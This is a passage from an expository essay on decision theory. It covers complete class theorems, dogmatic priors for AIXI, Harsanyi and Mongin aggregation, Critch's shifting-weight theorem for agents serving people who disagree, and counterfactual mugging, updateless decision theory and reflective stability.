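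*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same theorem for computable environments, again using buddy environments. Leike and Hutter add that the environments in the proof are quite simple, so the result also holds for smaller classes.

Requiring a positive weight on every environment doesn't solve the problem either. Leike and Hutter construct a dogmatic prior, which gives every computable environment some weight but gives far more to one that punishes any departure from a chosen policy. Until the agent departs from the policy, the punishing environment produces the same observations as an ordinary mixture of all the environments, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. If that ratio is 100 to 1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected reward from departing is at most about 0.01, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so.

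With such a prior, an agent could keep predicting binary digits by a method that is right only a third of the time, when random guessing would be right half the time. It would still be maximising expected reward and updating correctly, and its policy would be Pareto-optimal. If the agent has a finite lifetime, every policy has some such prior under which it is the only optimal one.

### What could restore the constraint

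The simplest remedy is to keep the likelihoods. If p is the prior probability of illness, the four weights must then be 0.9p, 0.1p, 0.2(1 − p) and 0.8(1 − p). As before, "treat on a negative" needs p to be both at most 2/11 and at least 8/9, which is impossible.

The doctor can rule out "treat on a negative" with less than this. That policy is optimal only if "well, tests positive" weighs at least as much as "ill, tests positive", and "ill, tests negative" at least as much as "well, tests negative". If all the weights are positive, both conditions can't hold for anyone who thinks ill patients are more likely to test positive than well ones. The doctor doesn't need to know how accurate the test is, but still needs that judgement about probabilities, which the theorem doesn't supply.

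Symmetry can sometimes supply the likelihoods. Suppose the doctor has records of ten ill patients, nine of whom tested positive, and ten well ones, two of whom did. The patient in the surgery is one of these twenty, but the doctor doesn't know which, so there are now twenty environments. "Treat on a negative" is Pareto-optimal among them. But if the doctor sees no reason to give one ill patient more weight than another, or one well patient more than another, the total weights on positive and negative tests must be in the ratio 9 to 1 for ill patients and 2 to 8 for well ones. These are the original likelihoods, which the doctor got by counting after deciding which cases to treat alike.

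It is much harder to say which cases are alike when the environments are all the computable ones. AIXI's prior gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, but the length of a program depends on the programming language. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller looked for a natural programming language by asking how easily languages simulate one another, and found that this method gives no answer. If we required any language used for a prior to be easy to translate to and from some reference language, we would still have to choose the reference language, as Leike and Hutter say.

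A constraint can also hold without likelihoods if the same fact affects several choices that the agent actually makes. The trader has two stalls in one summer, and a dry summer is dry at both. Selling umbrellas in town and deckchairs at the seaside does at least as well as selling ice cream in town and raincoats at the seaside in every kind of dry summer, however finely we divide them, and better in every wet one.

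The trader's original orders are Pareto-optimal only if the weather in the two places may differ. If the town is dry and the coast is wet, ordering ice cream for the town and raincoats for the coast scores 13 in total, more than any other pair of orders, so no other pair is a Pareto improvement. Counting this case as a possible environment is reasonable if the stalls are far apart, but not if they are on the same street.

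Values can play the same part as the weather. Suppose a hospital spends £1,000 to give one patient an extra day of health, and declines to spend £1,000 to give another patient ten. If both patients are in the hospital, moving the money gains nine days at no extra cost in every environment. (An agent may also care about what happens in environments other than its own, which raises different problems.)

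The theorem doesn't need likelihoods to support consistent trade-offs between choices that share the same facts or values. But it does need them, or something like them, to support one way of learning from evidence over another, because without them almost any pattern of reactions to evidence counts as updating on some prior.

### When the policy affects the environment

The tables also assume that an agent's policy doesn't influence which environment occurs. Suppose passing an exam is worth 10 to a student and studying costs 1. If the environments are "pass" and "fail", studying scores 9 and −1, while not studying scores 10 and 0. Not studying looks like a Pareto improvement only because the table ignores the effect of studying on whether the student passes.

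We can correct this by describing environments in terms of what would happen under each policy. The philosopher David Lewis called a full description of this kind a *dependency hypothesis*. On one such hypothesis, the student will pass only by studying, so studying scores 9 and not studying scores 0. Not studying is therefore no longer a Pareto improvement.

In *Bayesian Probability is for things that are Space-like Separated from You*, Scott Garrabrant argues that a similar problem limits the case for having probabilities at all. He pictures the world as a network of nodes, one of which is the agent, with arrows showing what affects what. Whatever affects the agent is in its past, and whatever the agent affects is in its future. Anything else is "space-like separated" from the agent. He borrows the term from physics, but he is thinking of the order in which things could be computed, not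 physical time.

According to Garrabrant, an agent doesn't need probabilities for its past, which it has observed. For things space-like separated from it, the agent can rely on the usual argument that anyone who departs from Bayesian probability could predict better in every world. But that argument assumes the facts don't depend on what the agent believes about them, so it doesn't apply to the agent's future.

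The best-known argument of this kind comes from the philosopher James Joyce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* illustrates it with someone who is 70 per cent confident that a coin landed heads and 60 per cent confident that it landed tails. If we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors, this person scores 0.45 if the coin landed heads and 0.65 if it landed tails. Confidence levels of 55 and 45 per cent score 0.405 and 0.605, which is lower in both cases. Joyce proved that for any degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate in every case.

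How the coin landed doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Garrabrant's example of a fact in the agent's future is the sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." The lowest possible inaccuracy here is 0.25, which an agent achieves by being 50 per cent confident in the sentence (which makes it false) and 100 per cent confident in its negation. Those add up to 150 per cent, which breaks the laws of probability. An agent that obeys those laws can do no better than 50 per cent for each, with an inaccuracy of 0.5. An agent that accepted every improvement in accuracy would therefore break the laws of probability for this sentence.

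Jennifer Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* discusses a less artificial case. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your confidence that you can do it. Suppose that you update your earlier opinions on this in the Bayesian way and end up 50 per cent confident. Your squared error will then be 0.25 whether or not you succeed. If you were certain of success, you would succeed, and if you were certain of failure, you would fail, so your error would be zero in either case.

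Carr thinks such cases show that the rules for rational belief don't tell us to maximise the accuracy of our beliefs as if adopting a belief were an ordinary act, so she doesn't conclude that you should be certain. She accepts that this means we can no longer justify those rules by saying that belief aims at the truth, and she thinks they need a new justification.

Commenters on Garrabrant's post disagreed about how much it matters that beliefs can affect the outcomes they predict. One said this happens all the time, as when believing "I am confident" helps to make it true. Another recalled a prediction-market game in which the organisers advised players always to write down their true probability, which is bad advice if the question is whether the last bet will be under 50 per cent. A critic replied that most of the future, such as the date when the Sun will engulf the Earth, doesn't depend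 on our beliefs, and that a Bayesian can include the agent in the model where it does.

The critic is right that this can rescue the theorem, since dependency hypotheses include the agent. But the weights then apply to hypotheses about what would happen under each policy, and they don't determine how confident the agent should be about its own handstand. Garrabrant says something close to this, and he accepts that much of our future also depends on things we don't influence, so we still need Bayesian probabilities to predict it.

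Demski raised Garrabrant's argument in the comments under *Complete Class*. A commenter called cousin_it thought that both of them overestimated the usefulness of probabilities, and preferred to give an agent a utility function over combinations of outcomes in all possible worlds. His example was Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and can't tell the awakenings apart. She doesn't influence the coin, yet the probability she should act on depends on what she cares about. Under squared-error scoring, her best forecast of heads is one third if every awakening counts and one half if each toss counts once.

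Demski replied that this didn't settle the matter. Whether we speak of probabilities, of how much an agent cares about each world, or just of utility, we are still relying on Pareto improvements, and Garrabrant claims that arguments of this kind fail once we allow for what the agent controls. Demski asked whether the theorem makes sense at all when sentences can refer to the agent's own beliefs. An environment that fixed the truth of every such sentence would also fix what the agent believes, leaving only one policy to score in it. The commenter called this a great question and tentatively suggested that it might require replacing ordinary logic, but had no idea what the replacement would look like.

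## Groups with shared and with differing beliefs

When Ana and Ben planned their weekend, each friend counted as one criterion. They wanted different things but agreed about how likely each day was to be free. Harsanyi's theorem about groups also relies on members agreeing about probabilities. If they disagree, a Pareto-optimal group may have to favour one person in some situations and another in others, even though it has a single weighting.

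### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi published his theorem in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. By then, critics had attacked the idea that social welfare is a plain sum of people's utilities, and the economist Abram Bergson had proposed replacing the sum with any function that suited one's ethical judgements. Harsanyi showed that a few assumptions about risk imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

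Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, gives the premises for a finite list of outcomes:

- Each person ranks lotteries over the outcomes by expected utility.
- The group also ranks them by expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions, plus a constant.

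To see why, suppose a lottery decides which of four activities Ana and Ben do together. Ana values a walk at 4, a swim at 1, and a film or a concert at 0. Ben values a concert at 4, a film at 1, and a walk or a swim at 0. If each activity has a 25 per cent chance, each friend's expected utility is 1.25. It is still 1.25 if the chances change to 30 per cent for the walk, 45 for the film, 5 for the swim and 20 for the concert. Both friends are therefore indifferent between the two lotteries, so the group must be too. This requires the group's utility function u to satisfy u(walk) + 4u(film) = 4u(swim) + u(concert). The functions that satisfy this equation are exactly the weighted sums of Ana's and Ben's utilities, plus a constant.

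Hänni's proof works the same way for any number of people and outcomes. If the group's utility function isn't such a sum, part of it is perpendicular to every person's utility function. Shifting the probabilities slightly in that direction leaves every person indifferent but changes the group's expected utility, which violates the third premise.

These premises allow negative weights. A group that always wanted the opposite of what its members wanted would satisfy all three. If we also require the group to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, we can choose weights that are all zero or more.

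The complete class theorem assumes less than Harsanyi's theorem. It applies to a group that makes one Pareto-optimal choice from a convex set, even if the group has no preferences about anything else, and the weighting it provides covers only that choice. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group has a single expected-utility preference over all lotteries, so its weighting is global.

Suppose Ana and Ben like to settle Saturday by tossing a coin between the walk and the film, and Sunday by tossing one between the swim and the concert. If the group maximises expected utility, it chooses these tosses only if it is indifferent between the walk and the film, and between the swim and the concert. By the independence axiom, it must then also be indifferent between a toss for the walk or the concert, worth 2 to each friend, and a toss for the film or the swim, worth 0.5 to each. But both friends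 prefer the first toss, so a group that respects unanimous preferences can't be indifferent. Ana and Ben could reply that they never agreed to have a single preference over all lotteries, and that Harsanyi's premises don't give them a reason to.

Hänni notes that if a group has probabilities for the choices it will face, we can apply a stricter Pareto condition to its whole pattern of choices. The earlier proof about separate choices used this stricter condition, so it didn't have to assume a group preference.

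### When people's utilities change

Harsanyi's theorem takes everyone's utilities as fixed. If Ana stops liking walking, we can apply the theorem again to her new utilities, but the weights may be different. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this in 1986 because he thought a proper derivation of utilitarianism should give weights that don't depend on the utilities they multiply. Wei Dai's complaint is similar, but it concerns sets of options rather than sets of utility functions.

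Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, studied rules that give a group ranking for every possible set of utility functions. He kept Harsanyi's premises for each set and added independence of irrelevant alternatives, which here means that the group's ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, such a rule must use the same weights for every set of utility functions, and those weights are unique apart from their scale.

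Suppose two options are worth (2, 0) and (0, 1) to Ana and Ben. With equal weights the group prefers the first, and if Ben's weight is three times Ana's it prefers the second. If the friends then change their minds only about some third option, their utilities for these two stay the same. The added condition therefore prevents the group from reversing its ranking of the two, so it can't switch between these weightings.

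In Harsanyi's original version, the weights may not be unique. If Ana and Ben have identical tastes, weights of 1 and 3 give the same group utility as weights of 2 and 2. Mongin's rule must also work for friends with different tastes, and those cases determine the weights.

Not everyone will accept the independence condition. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) mentions relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. If Ana discovers something she likes twice as much as anything else, this rule halves the weight of her other preferences. Someone who thinks that is fair will want the weights to depend on the utilities.

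Mongin's rule also needs utilities whose sizes can be compared between people. If Ana gains 3 from an option and Ben loses 2, equal weights favour it. Halving all of Ana's utilities doesn't change her preferences among lotteries, but she then gains only 1.5 and the group rejects the option. Mongin proves that if a rule ignores such rescaling and satisfies independence and a strong Pareto condition, one person's strict preferences always prevail. So lottery preferences alone can't determine how much weight each person gets.

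Mongin gets equal weights by also requiring that swapping people's names makes no difference. In another argument, by Harsanyi, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone in the group and maximises expected utility. Mongin and Pivato point out that if the observer can use unequal chances, each choice of chances gives a different weighted sum, and we have no way of selecting one.

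Sen also objected that a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe choices among lotteries and may not measure how well off the person is. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) reply by imagining a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. If the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's premises, and people's welfare varies enough, the welfare numbers must be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who accepts the premises must then maximise some weighted sum of welfare. Sen could still deny that a utilitarian must treat risk this way.

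### Alice, Bob and the cake

The results so far assume that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. As Mongin and Pivato say, this assumption suits a roulette wheel better than a horse race, where bettors usually assign different probabilities to the outcomes.

Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 30 per cent chance. They will share a cake, and each values any share in proportion to its size. An even split is worth 0.5 to each. If they instead agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it rains and Bob gets it when it doesn't, Alice expects 0.8 and Bob expects 0.7, so both prefer the bet to the even split.

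Let P_A(x) and P_B(x) be the probabilities that Alice and Bob give to an observation x. Let u_A(a | x) and u_B(a | x) be Alice's and Bob's expected utilities from action a after x, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. If a policy takes action a(x) after x, Alice's advance score is the sum of P_A(x) · u_A(a(x) | x) over all observations, and Bob's is the same sum with P_B and u_B.

If the policy is Pareto-optimal and the pair can mix policies, the complete class theorem gives initial weights w_A and w_B for which it maximises

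Σₓ [ w_A · P_A(x) · u_A(a(x) | x) + w_B · P_B(x) · u_B(a(x) | x) ].

As with the doctor's test results, the policy maximises each bracket separately. After x happens, each person's current weight is therefore their initial weight times the probability they gave to x, which is w_A · P_A(x) for Alice and w_B · P_B(x) for Bob.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is 8:3 after rain and 2:7 after a dry day. Alice therefore gets the cake if it rains, and Bob gets it if it stays dry.

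Critch proved the general result for policies with many steps in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and Critch and Russell gave a later version in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). Critch was thinking of countries that might build a powerful AI system together, and hoped to make sharing one more attractive than racing to build separate ones.

The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on Alice's side with probability w_A and on Bob's with probability w_B, where the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If it lands on Alice's side, the world works as she believes and we score outcomes by her utility function, and likewise for Bob. The agent never sees the coin. A policy that maximises the weighted sum is an ordinary optimal policy for this imaginary problem, so we can find it by working backwards from the last step. After any series of observations, the current weights are proportional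 to the probabilities, given those observations, that the coin landed on each side. If the agent's actions affect what it observes, we calculate them from the probability each person gives to the observations when the agent takes those actions.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number. The ratio between the weights therefore never changes, as in Harsanyi's fixed weighting.

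Critch calls a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both people. Critch and Russell use the usual, stricter definition, under which a policy that maximises the weighted sum is certain to be Pareto-optimal only if both initial weights are positive.

### Telling changing influence from inconsistency

In this example, all ways of dividing the cake tie under equal weights that never change, so the pair could be using the weather to break the tie. Someone who saw only what happened to the cake might think the pair had changed their minds about who mattered more.

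Critch and Russell's own example rules this out. In it, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. Each expects 27 if the cake goes to whoever was right, and 20 if it is always halved. Giving Alice the whole cake requires her current weight to be at least twice Bob's, and giving Bob the whole cake requires the reverse, so no fixed weights allow both. But equal initial weights become 9:1 after a red cake and 1:9 after a green one, which allows both choices.

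To test for a real inconsistency, we can find the current weights that would support the choice made after each observation, then divide each person's current weight by the probability that person gave to the observation. This gives the initial proportions that each choice allows. If some initial proportions fit every choice, they are a global weighting. If no initial proportions fit every choice, the policy isn't Pareto-optimal in advance, so another policy is better for at least one person and worse for nobody, judged by each person's own beliefs.

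The table applies the test to the cake on a wet or dry day, assuming Alice and Bob value shares in proportion to their size. The middle columns give the possible ratios of Alice's initial weight to Bob's.

| Policy | Ratio from the choice if wet | Ratio from the choice if dry | Scores for Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice if wet, Bob if dry | At least 3/8 | At most 7/2 | 0.8 and 0.7 |
| Always Alice | At least 3/8 | At least 7/2 | 1 and 0 |
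| Always an even split | Exactly 3/8 | Exactly 7/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Bob if wet, Alice if dry | At most 3/8 | At least 7/2 | 0.2 and 0.3 |

The even split fails the test because no single initial ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's leads to current weights of 1:1 in both kinds of weather. The initial ratio would have to be 3:8 for the weights to be 1:1 after rain, but 7:2 for them to be 1:1 after a dry day. The bet, which favours different people on different days, passes the test with any initial ratio from 3:8 to 7:2.

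We can't run this test without knowing what Alice and Bob believed. If the current ratios after wet and dry days differ, we can always find beliefs that would explain the difference. For example, giving the cake to Bob if it rains would make sense if Bob expected rain and Alice didn't.

We can detect some inconsistencies without knowing anyone's beliefs. The current weights should be the same for any two choices that follow the same observation. If Ana and Ben already know that both days are free when they decide how to split each one, differing beliefs can't explain weights of 1:4 for Saturday and 4:1 for Sunday. The weights also shouldn't change after an observation to which both people had assigned the same probability.

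### What happens to the loser

Under the theorem, someone can end up with almost no influence. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and share a new cake every day, and each treats the days as independent and keeps the same forecast throughout. If the first two days are wet, Alice gets the third day's cake whatever the weather. If eight of the first ten days are wet, the weights become about 209:1 in Alice's favour, and Bob then gets no cake even on dry days.

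Both of them would have wanted this beforehand, though it looks harsh. Awarding the third cake on the third day's weather alone is worth 0.8 to Alice and 0.7 to Bob. Giving it to Alice if at least two of the three days are wet, and otherwise to Bob, is worth 0.896 to Alice and 0.784 to Bob. Each thinks three days of weather are more likely than one to prove them right, so each prefers to bet on all three.

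Bob's influence falls this far only because he was so sure of himself. If he had given a 10 per cent chance to Alice's theory of the weather and 90 per cent to his own, his probability for any series of wet and dry days would be at least a tenth of hers. If they started with equal weights, her weight could then never be more than ten times his, so he would still get his way whenever he had more than ten times as much at stake. If he had instead said that rain was impossible, a single wet day would permanently end his influence.

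The pair could also limit the stakes. If each always gets a quarter of the cake and they bet only on the remaining half, Alice expects 0.65 and Bob 0.6. Both expect less than from the full bet but more than from an even split. The theorem still applies, with fewer policies to choose from. Critch and Russell accept that these arrangements help only if people will stick to them after their bets are settled.

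None of this makes the initial weights fair. Critch points out that a policy serving only one of the two people is Pareto-optimal, though nobody would expect two countries to agree on it.

Critch acknowledges that it is a little counterintuitive for someone to get more cake because they predicted the weather well, and suggests that the result may describe something that happens within a single person. Suppose you are torn between two outlooks, each combining a view of how the world works with a view of what matters. If you followed the theorem, you would give an outlook's values more weight when it predicted well. Critch thinks this might feel like finding the answer to a moral question, although he notes that people often regard mixing facts and values in this way as a mistake.

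### Why the group has no single belief

Alice and Bob have one weighting, but in general we can't describe them as one expected-utility maximiser with a single belief about the weather and a single utility function for cake. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) proved results of this kind, and the cake example shows why they hold.

Suppose some of the cake can go uneaten, so that Alice's share can change without affecting Bob's. The group must choose between one slice for Alice if it rains and four slices for Alice if it stays dry. Alice thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, so she expects 0.8 of a slice from each option and is indifferent. Bob gets nothing either way. The group should therefore be indifferent too, and if it cares about Alice, its probability of rain must be 0.8. Now suppose the choice is between seven slices for Bob if it rains and three if it stays dry. Bob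 thinks the probability of rain is 0.3, so he is indifferent, and Alice gets nothing either way. If the group cares about Bob, its probability of rain must therefore be 0.3. It can't hold both probabilities, so it has to ignore either Alice or Bob.

We can avoid the contradiction by letting the group's utility for cake depend on the weather. With a 55 per cent probability of rain, for example, the group could value a slice for Alice at 16/11 on a wet day and 4/9 on a dry one, and a slice for Bob at 6/11 and 14/9. These values keep the earlier ratios of 8:3 and 2:7. But neither person thinks cake matters more in the rain, and the values change with the weather only because of their bet. The 55 per cent is arbitrary, since we could adjust the values to fit any other probability between 0 and 1.

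Mongin and Pivato describe the problem as a conflict between two ways of respecting people's preferences. Society can respect the preferences people have in advance, based on their own probabilities, or it can respect their preferences over final outcomes and handle the uncertainty using its own probabilities. Society can do both when everyone has the same probabilities, but it may have to choose when people's probabilities differ. Critch's theorem uses the first approach.

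### When agreement rests on contradictory beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, argue that society shouldn't always respect preferences that everyone shares. They describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, and they can't both be right. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that their agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it.

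They call such agreement *spurious unanimity*, a term from Mongin. The two men want different things to happen and expect different things to happen, and these disagreements cancel out. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) report that both Mongin and Gilboa's group trace the impossibility results to cases like this.

Gilboa and colleagues therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options for which all members agree on the probability of each possible outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such options, society must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs.

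If Alice's and Bob's beliefs are weighted equally, the group gives rain a probability of 0.55. Suppose each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30, as in Critch and Russell's example. By their own beliefs, the bet is worth 24 to Alice and 21 to Bob, while an even split is worth 20 to each, so both want the bet. But if the group also weights their utilities equally, it prefers the even split, because the split gives a total of 40 and the bet always gives a total of 30.

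The group seems less clearly right about the cake than about the duel. Nobody dies in the cake bet, and we usually let adults make small bets. But a planner choosing on the bettors' behalf knows that at least one of their forecasts is wrong, and may not want to leave one person without cake because of a wrong forecast.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose another restriction. A change that everyone prefers counts as an improvement only if some shared belief could justify it for all of them. If Alice likes icing and Bob likes sponge, trading his icing for her sponge passes this test whatever anyone believes about the weather. The bet fails because it is better than an even split for Alice only if rain is more than two-thirds likely, and for Bob only if rain is less than one-third likely, so no shared belief could justify it for both.

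Some groups have ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain between 70 and 80 per cent, and Bob between 20 and 30. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), earlier work by Danan and others showed that if a group respects unanimous preferences among people with the same tastes, its beliefs must stay within the span of its members' beliefs, here 20 to 80 per cent. The new paper gives a condition that also limits how narrow the group's range can be. For every way of choosing one probability from each member's range, such as 80 per cent for Alice and 30 for Bob, the group's range must include some weighted average of the chosen probabilities.

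Agreement about probabilities can also mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) criticises the 2004 condition because it can require society to go against what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information. Suppose a hidden card shows a number from 1 to 4. Alice has learned that the number is 1 or 2, and Bob that it is 2 or 3. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is odd, so each is indifferent between a ticket that pays if the number is odd and one that pays if a fair coin lands heads. The condition then requires society to be indifferent too. But if Alice and Bob pooled their information, they would know that the number is 2 and that the first ticket is worthless.

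Private information is a problem for Critch's theorem too. He assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob's forecast relied on weather station data that Alice hasn't seen, she would do better to learn from the forecast than to bet against it. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her initial weight in return for Bob's information, but leaves the terms of that trade for future work.

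## Whether an agent has reason to choose its policy in advance

Alice and Bob both wanted to bet the cake on the weather. But once it has rained, Bob gets nothing by keeping to the bet, and he would get half the cake if Alice agreed to cancel it. A single agent can face the same difficulty when the plan that looked best beforehand turns out badly.

The argument for a global weighting depends on gains that come only from coordinating choices across situations, and a single choice can lose them. For example, if Ana and Ben have already split Saturday, no plan for Sunday is better for both than splitting that day too, because more time at the concert would leave Ana less time to swim.

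An agent that still has many choices ahead can gain by picking one weighting now and using it for all of them. That gain isn't available when only one choice is left, so the agent then needs some other reason to follow a plan it would have liked to make earlier.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes someone in this position. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

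Nesov rules out the easy reasons to pay. You first hear about the game after the toss, so you had no chance to sign a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option. You will never meet Omega again, so paying now can't earn you anything in later rounds. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches of a many-worlds universe, so you can't count on richer copies of yourself elsewhere.

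If each dollar counts as one point, paying scores 10,000 in the heads environment and −100 in the tails environment, while refusing scores 0 in both. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. If heads has weight p and tails has weight 1 − p, paying has the higher weighted total when p is above 1/101, and refusing has the higher total when p is below 1/101. Refusing therefore maximises some weightings, but the coin is fair, and those weightings would suit a coin that almost never lands heads.

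Now suppose that before the toss, knowing nothing about Omega, you could bet $100 at even odds that the coin would land heads.

| Policy | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Decline the bet, pay Omega | 10,000 | −100 |
| Decline the bet, refuse Omega | 0 | 0 |
| Take the bet, pay Omega | 10,100 | −200 |
| Take the bet, refuse Omega | 100 | −100 |

Declining the bet and paying Omega is a Pareto improvement on taking the bet and refusing to pay. Taking the bet makes sense only with a weight of at least one half on heads, and refusing only with a weight of at most 1/101, so no weighting supports both. Even at better odds, anyone who risks $100 on tails to win less than $10,000 on heads, and later refuses to pay Omega, has passed up the same improvement.

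By the time Omega asks, however, you have already lost the bet, so paying would leave you $200 down instead of $100. The improvement was available only to someone choosing both actions together.

The example also shows when updating on evidence can go wrong. Updating the weights gave the doctor the best policy because the doctor's action after a positive test affected only the scores of patients who tested positive. With Omega, what you would do after tails also affects your score after heads. If you update on tails, you give heads a weight of zero and so ignore this effect.

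### Acting on a plan you never made

Some philosophers think an agent should stick to a good plan even when it would choose differently if it started afresh. Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. A resolute agent who had planned to pay Omega would pay, but Nesov's agent never had the chance to make a plan.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, doesn't require the agent to have actually made a plan. An updateless agent works out which policy would have been best according to its prior and follows it. With even odds, the policy of paying is worth an average of $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent treats its decision as influencing both the heads branch and the tails branch. According to the same page, an agent using causal decision theory refuses, because nothing it does now can cause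 a payment after heads, and an agent using evidential decision theory also refuses.

The updateless agent has a stronger case in a symmetric version. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while one that always refuses gets nothing. Always paying is a Pareto improvement, so no weighting supports always refusing, even without a side bet.

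An agent that judges by what it now knows will still refuse. After heads, it reasons that Omega's prediction about tails is already fixed, so paying would lose it $100 and gain it nothing. It reasons the same way after tails. Anyone who foresaw this would want to commit in advance to paying, and would expect to be $9,900 better off whether the coin landed heads or tails.

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes problems by who benefits from updatelessness. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction. If it does so and then treats the contents as settled, it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the closed box empty. If the agent decides without using what it worked out, it takes only the closed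 box and gets the million. The benefit here goes to the agent that makes the decision, in the situation it is actually in.

In Nesov's problem, the gain goes to a possible self that the agent no longer believes exists. The essay calls this kind of problem "mixed-upside" and the first kind "all-upside". Someone could accept updateless reasoning in all-upside problems, because it makes them richer, and still want another argument before paying Omega.

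### Judging by what is now known

The case against paying is that you know the coin landed tails. Nesov asks whether giving up $100 for a benefit that is "only counterfactual" can be an example of winning. Someone who would have bought fire insurance if anyone had offered it has no reason to send an insurer the premium a year later, when the house hasn't burned down. Omega would have paid out after heads, whereas the insurer wouldn't have paid for a fire, but in both cases the person paying will never receive anything in return.

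According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people say they would pay if Omega regularly makes such offers. This is easy to explain without updateless reasoning, because a reputation for paying is then worth thousands of dollars in later rounds. We can't infer from it what to do when Omega makes the offer only once.

Supporters of each view tend to assume their own standpoint. Paying is better if we judge decision rules by how well they do on average before the toss, but refusing is better if we judge a decision by what it achieves given everything the agent knows. An updateless thinker can say that the heads branch is part of the problem, and the critic can reply that the agent has learned it didn't happen, but neither point settles which standpoint to use.

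The advance view also depends on which environments the agent's prior includes. A comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* describes hypothetical lizards who reward only those who reject counterfactual muggings everywhere else. Suppose we add an environment in which the lizards pay $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Declining the bet and paying Omega scores 0 there, while taking the bet and refusing Omega scores 10,000, so the first policy is no longer a Pareto improvement on the second. Pareto-optimality alone doesn't justify ignoring this environment, though most people would give it hardly any weight.

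An agent's early prior may also be a poor guide. According to another comment in that discussion, the original idea of open-mindedness was to let the agent revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reflects on how to set priors. This seems sensible, since an agent shouldn't have to follow a plan based on a list of possibilities that it now knows was incomplete. But we then need a way to tell a correction to the prior from an ordinary update. Otherwise, after seeing tails, the agent could "correct" its prior by ruling out heads.

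Anyone who thinks they might meet Omega has an ordinary reason to commit to paying. Someone who has made no commitment and already knows the coin landed tails can refuse without being inconsistent about the facts, but they have to accept that, before learning the result, they would have wanted to be an agent who pays.

### Choosing a successor

An agent can also settle future choices in advance by deciding who will make them. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that think as it does in that respect. He contrasts this with merely approving of such successors. An agent that accepts anything with a high enough expected utility would approve of another agent like itself, but it might also build one that maximises expected utility, since that would be good enough too.

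Researchers also call the preservation of an agent's properties *tiling*. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch tiling results for several versions of updateless decision theory, examining when expected-utility maximisers that use them keep their properties. The April 2026 post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* instead starts with agents that choose successors like themselves and tries to prove that they must maximise expected utility.

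In the post, a situation is an ordered list of options. Each option is a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. There are finitely many outcomes, and every situation has the same number of options. An agent may choose an option outright or randomise among them. The theorem has two axioms.

- **Consequentialism:** the agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries. If it sees the same list twice, it responds in the same way.
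- **Reflective stability:** a leader must choose a successor who will then face one of several situations, with probabilities that don't depend on who gets the job. If some candidate would produce the same lottery as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice must give the overall lottery that this candidate would give.

The first axiom is weaker than its name suggests. Even an agent that always takes the first option on the list satisfies it. The main step of the proof is to show that the second axiom excludes such agents.

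### Opposite directions

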